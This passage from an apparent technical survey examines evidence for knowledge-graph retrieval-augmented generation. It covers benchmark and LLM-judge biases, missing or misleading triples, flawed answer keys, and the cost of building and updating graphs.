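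The test probably favours graphs, because the researchers wrote its questions from entities and relations they had extracted from the documents. A three-point lead on it is therefore weak support for using a graph with well-organised guidelines.

Xiang and colleagues also do not report separate scores for questions in which a condition changes the answer, so their results provide little evidence about exceptions. An answer that named a standard treatment for the wrong stage might still receive partial credit for being close in meaning to the reference answer. A better test would ask about the same cancer twice, changing only the stage or an earlier treatment, and count a pair as correct only if both answers were right.

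### Judges that prefer the first or longer answer

Summaries and other long answers have no single correct wording, so researchers often ask a language model which of two answers is better. When Han and colleagues swapped the order of a summary based on passages and one from GraphRAG's local search, GPT-4o's preferences changed substantially and sometimes reversed. The order also affected GPT-5.4, but less.

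*How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) tested the judge with pairs of answers from the same graph system, so neither side had a better method. The answer that came first was still much more likely to win. Answers averaged about 200 tokens, and when two had similar content, a difference of 25 tokens could produce a gap of over 50% in win rates. Repeating the same comparison also gave different results.

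These biases weaken the evidence for graph systems whose gains were measured by having a model choose between answers. Askin and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4 to judge their web-search method, and answers that draw on more retrieved material are often longer. Showing each pair of answers in both orders, matching their lengths and repeating the judgment would reduce the problem. For short factual questions, comparing answers with a reliable key avoids most of it.

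### When the needed triple is missing

Researchers usually study gaps in a knowledge graph by deleting triples from one that contains the answer. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) did this with two sets of questions based on Freebase, deleting triples on the path from the question to the answer, such as the one giving Cupertino's time zone. With those triples missing, Think-on-Graph, in which the model chooses where to search next, could do worse than the same model without a graph.

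Tests on SimpleQA give similar evidence without any deletions. *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* reports that, with Llama 4 Scout, Think-on-Graph scored 10.7% and Generate-on-Graph 10.5%, while the model scored 11.7% by reasoning from memory. The differences are small, but they show that a graph without the answer may not help.

A failed lookup does more harm when the system always returns its top-ranked triples, even if they are irrelevant. The method of Baek and colleagues works this way, and Linders and Tomczak point out that it fell below its no-evidence baseline when it failed to find relevant triples. A minimum similarity score would let such a system return no triples when none score high enough.

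The effect of missing evidence also depends on where the gap is. *MissDiag* (2026) tested trained graph systems, prompting methods, agents and plain language models with different parts of the evidence removed. Removing evidence next to the answer lowered scores most consistently, while removing what the paper calls source context could make no difference or even help. So if approval A17 has its own node in the plant's graph, the triple linking A17 to fluorocarbon is the most important one to protect. *MissDiag* also warns that a lower score after a deletion is hard to interpret, because it combines the effects of the missing evidence, the system's response to the gap and the way the test marks answers.

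A model that has learned Cupertino's time zone can still answer correctly after the triple is deleted from the graph. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* that current graph systems have limited ability to reason around missing facts and often fall back on memorised answers. Tests that delete common facts therefore overestimate how well these systems handle missing private facts, such as the entry in the Leith log.

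Some systems, such as *Explore-over-Graph*, try to fill the gap by predicting missing links. It scores possible triples with ComplEx, a method that represents entities and relations as lists of complex numbers and learns from the existing graph which combinations are likely. This should work for facts that follow a pattern, but if one P40 is an unrecorded exception, the method would probably still predict nitrile, because every other P40 in the graph takes it.

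A model can also fill a gap in the graph correctly from memory, with no source passage to support the link, which leaves an engineer no way to check the seal before fitting it. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) compares seven methods on graphs with two levels of deletion. It checks whether each added link matches a deleted triple, and separately whether a source passage fully supports the link. The test's text collection included articles about the entities on the reasoning paths, so finding a supporting passage should be easier there than in a plant's own records.

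### When the model has the triple and still gets it wrong

*Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* also records how often the finished graph contained the correct answer. These are the results on SimpleQA.

| Model | Accuracy, graph from memory | Accuracy, graph with search | Answer present in graph with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.9% | 43.3% | 48.1% |
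| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.6% | 35.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.1% | 37.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.6% | 21.3% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% | 49.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the answer in its graph most often, but search did not improve its accuracy. On at least a quarter of the questions, Gemini answered incorrectly even though its graph contained the correct answer. The researchers limited each output to 256 tokens, which might have cut off a model that reasons at length, so the failure may not be typical of Gemini. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy almost matched the share of its graphs that contained the answer. A developer who measured only whether the search found the answer would rank Gemini first, although it answered fewer questions correctly than any other model except Qwen.

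Larger graphs can make the problem worse. On HotpotQA, the models built larger graphs for questions that needed more steps, and accuracy fell. Harder questions would lower accuracy anyway, but the researchers also suggest that the extra entities make the right one harder to pick out.

*Mindful-RAG* (2024) examined the failures of a graph-based system on WebQSP and attributed most of them to the model's reasoning. The rest came from the structure of the graph, limited processing of the question, or unsuitable scoring of answers. Current models reason much better than those of 2024, so reasoning may now account for a smaller share of failures.

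A model can also reject a triple because it conflicts with what it has learned. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) changed one link in a graph and asked questions that take two steps to answer. Models often ignored the change and answered from memory. In other cases they relied too heavily on the new statement and failed to use what they already knew. These errors resemble the two at Leith that adding a log entry cannot fix, where the model ignores the exception or applies it to every plant. Simple fine-tuning taught the models shortcuts or damaged what they knew. Pretraining on altered facts helped with counterfactual questions but could lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

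The opposite risk is that a model relies on a bad graph. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) replaced whole subgraphs in the prompts of six models. F1 was 0.068 lower than with no evidence, though two of the models showed no such drop. The paper cites an earlier test in which deliberately misleading triples cut another system's F1 from 70% to 38%. The two results are hard to compare because their baselines differ, but they suggest that the harm depends on the model and on how plausible the false triples are.

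### Questions taken from the graph

Many benchmarks turn a graph's triples into questions, then test whether a system with that graph can answer them. WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions do this with Freebase, and Sui and colleagues made sure that DBpedia could answer all of their questions. This makes marking easier but guarantees that the graph covers every question. Zhou and colleagues add that many benchmark questions need only one triple that is already in the graph, so a high score may reflect simple lookup without reasoning.

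The answer keys have problems too. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) describes a manual check of more than 1,000 questions from 16 widely used sets. In a sample of 300 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, only 49.33% were correct. More than half the sets scored below 60%, because of wrong answers and ambiguous or trivial questions. Marking by exact match also rejects some correct answers that are worded differently from the key.

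These errors may inflate the scores of graph systems. For example, graph enrichment raised GPT-4o mini's score on ComplexWebQuestions by 12 points, to 70.8%. If only about half the questions are sound, a system can reach 70.8% only by matching the answer key on many flawed ones. A system that reads Freebase can easily match the key when the keyed answer is an outdated fact from Freebase, while a model that gives the current fact is marked wrong. Repeating the comparison on a corrected set would show how much of the gain remains.

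The benchmarks also cover the wrong facts for judging selective grounding. Their questions often concern well-known people, places and films, for which a strong model may not need a graph. Few contain a relation with a qualifier, and none of the comparisons above reports accuracy on exceptions separately. The questions about timing in MultiHop-RAG come closest to testing such relations, and graph methods gained most on them. This gain is encouraging, but the questions also draw on several documents, so it may come mostly from joining facts rather than from handling dates.

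There are also few careful studies. Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference*, searched academic libraries systematically and selected only nine publications for detailed analysis. They concluded that graphs can significantly improve benchmark scores, but this does not establish how well the gains carry over to an organisation's own records.

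### What building and updating a graph costs

Extracting a graph takes much longer than indexing passages because a language model has to read every document. Han and colleagues measured this difference on MultiHop-RAG.

| Method | Building | Retrieval | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 135 s | 1,724 s | 127 MB |
| Extracted triples | 7,702 s | 14,434 s | 117 MB |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 5,560 s | 1,249 s | 165 MB |

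Building either graph took over 40 times as long as indexing the passages. Searching the triples was about eight times slower than searching the passages, partly because the system calls a language model to expand the list of entities. GraphRAG was slightly faster than passage search once its summaries existed, so it could make up some of the build time over many questions.

HippoRAG2 needed far more processing for a modest gain. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, it used 17.4 million tokens in total, against 4.9 million for passages, and scored 52.5% against 51.1%. On a test with long documents, it used 220.6 million tokens against 32.9 million. It scored higher on that test's questions that span several documents (40.3% against 35.1%) but lower on those about a single document (33.8% against 37.5%).

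Answering questions can also take many tokens. For the cancer guidelines, Xiang and colleagues counted an average of 954 prompt tokens per question with passages and 1,020 with HippoRAG2. LightRAG used about 100,000 and GraphRAG's global search about 333,000. HippoRAG2 was still the most accurate of these methods on questions that required joining facts, despite its much smaller prompts than LightRAG's and GraphRAG's.

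*Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews efforts to reduce the time and resources needed to build and search graphs. The original GraphRAG took 281 minutes to index a million tokens with GPT-4, and another study found that building a graph used 10 to 20 times the resources of building an ordinary text index. LinearRAG, which does not extract relations, cut indexing time by more than 77%. Searching for a subgraph in a dense graph could still take over 600 seconds, though reusing earlier results made one system almost seven times faster.

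Wang and colleagues report that most systems build the graph from a fixed snapshot of the documents and have to rebuild all of it after even a minor change. EraRAG, a newer system, assigns new text to existing groups in the graph and reduces update time by 95%. At Leith, a system that waited for a monthly rebuild could recommend nitrile for weeks after the plant had switched to fluorocarbon. Entering approval A17 by hand would avoid the delay and the need for extraction, but someone would have to write and check the entry, and none of these studies measured how much work that takes.
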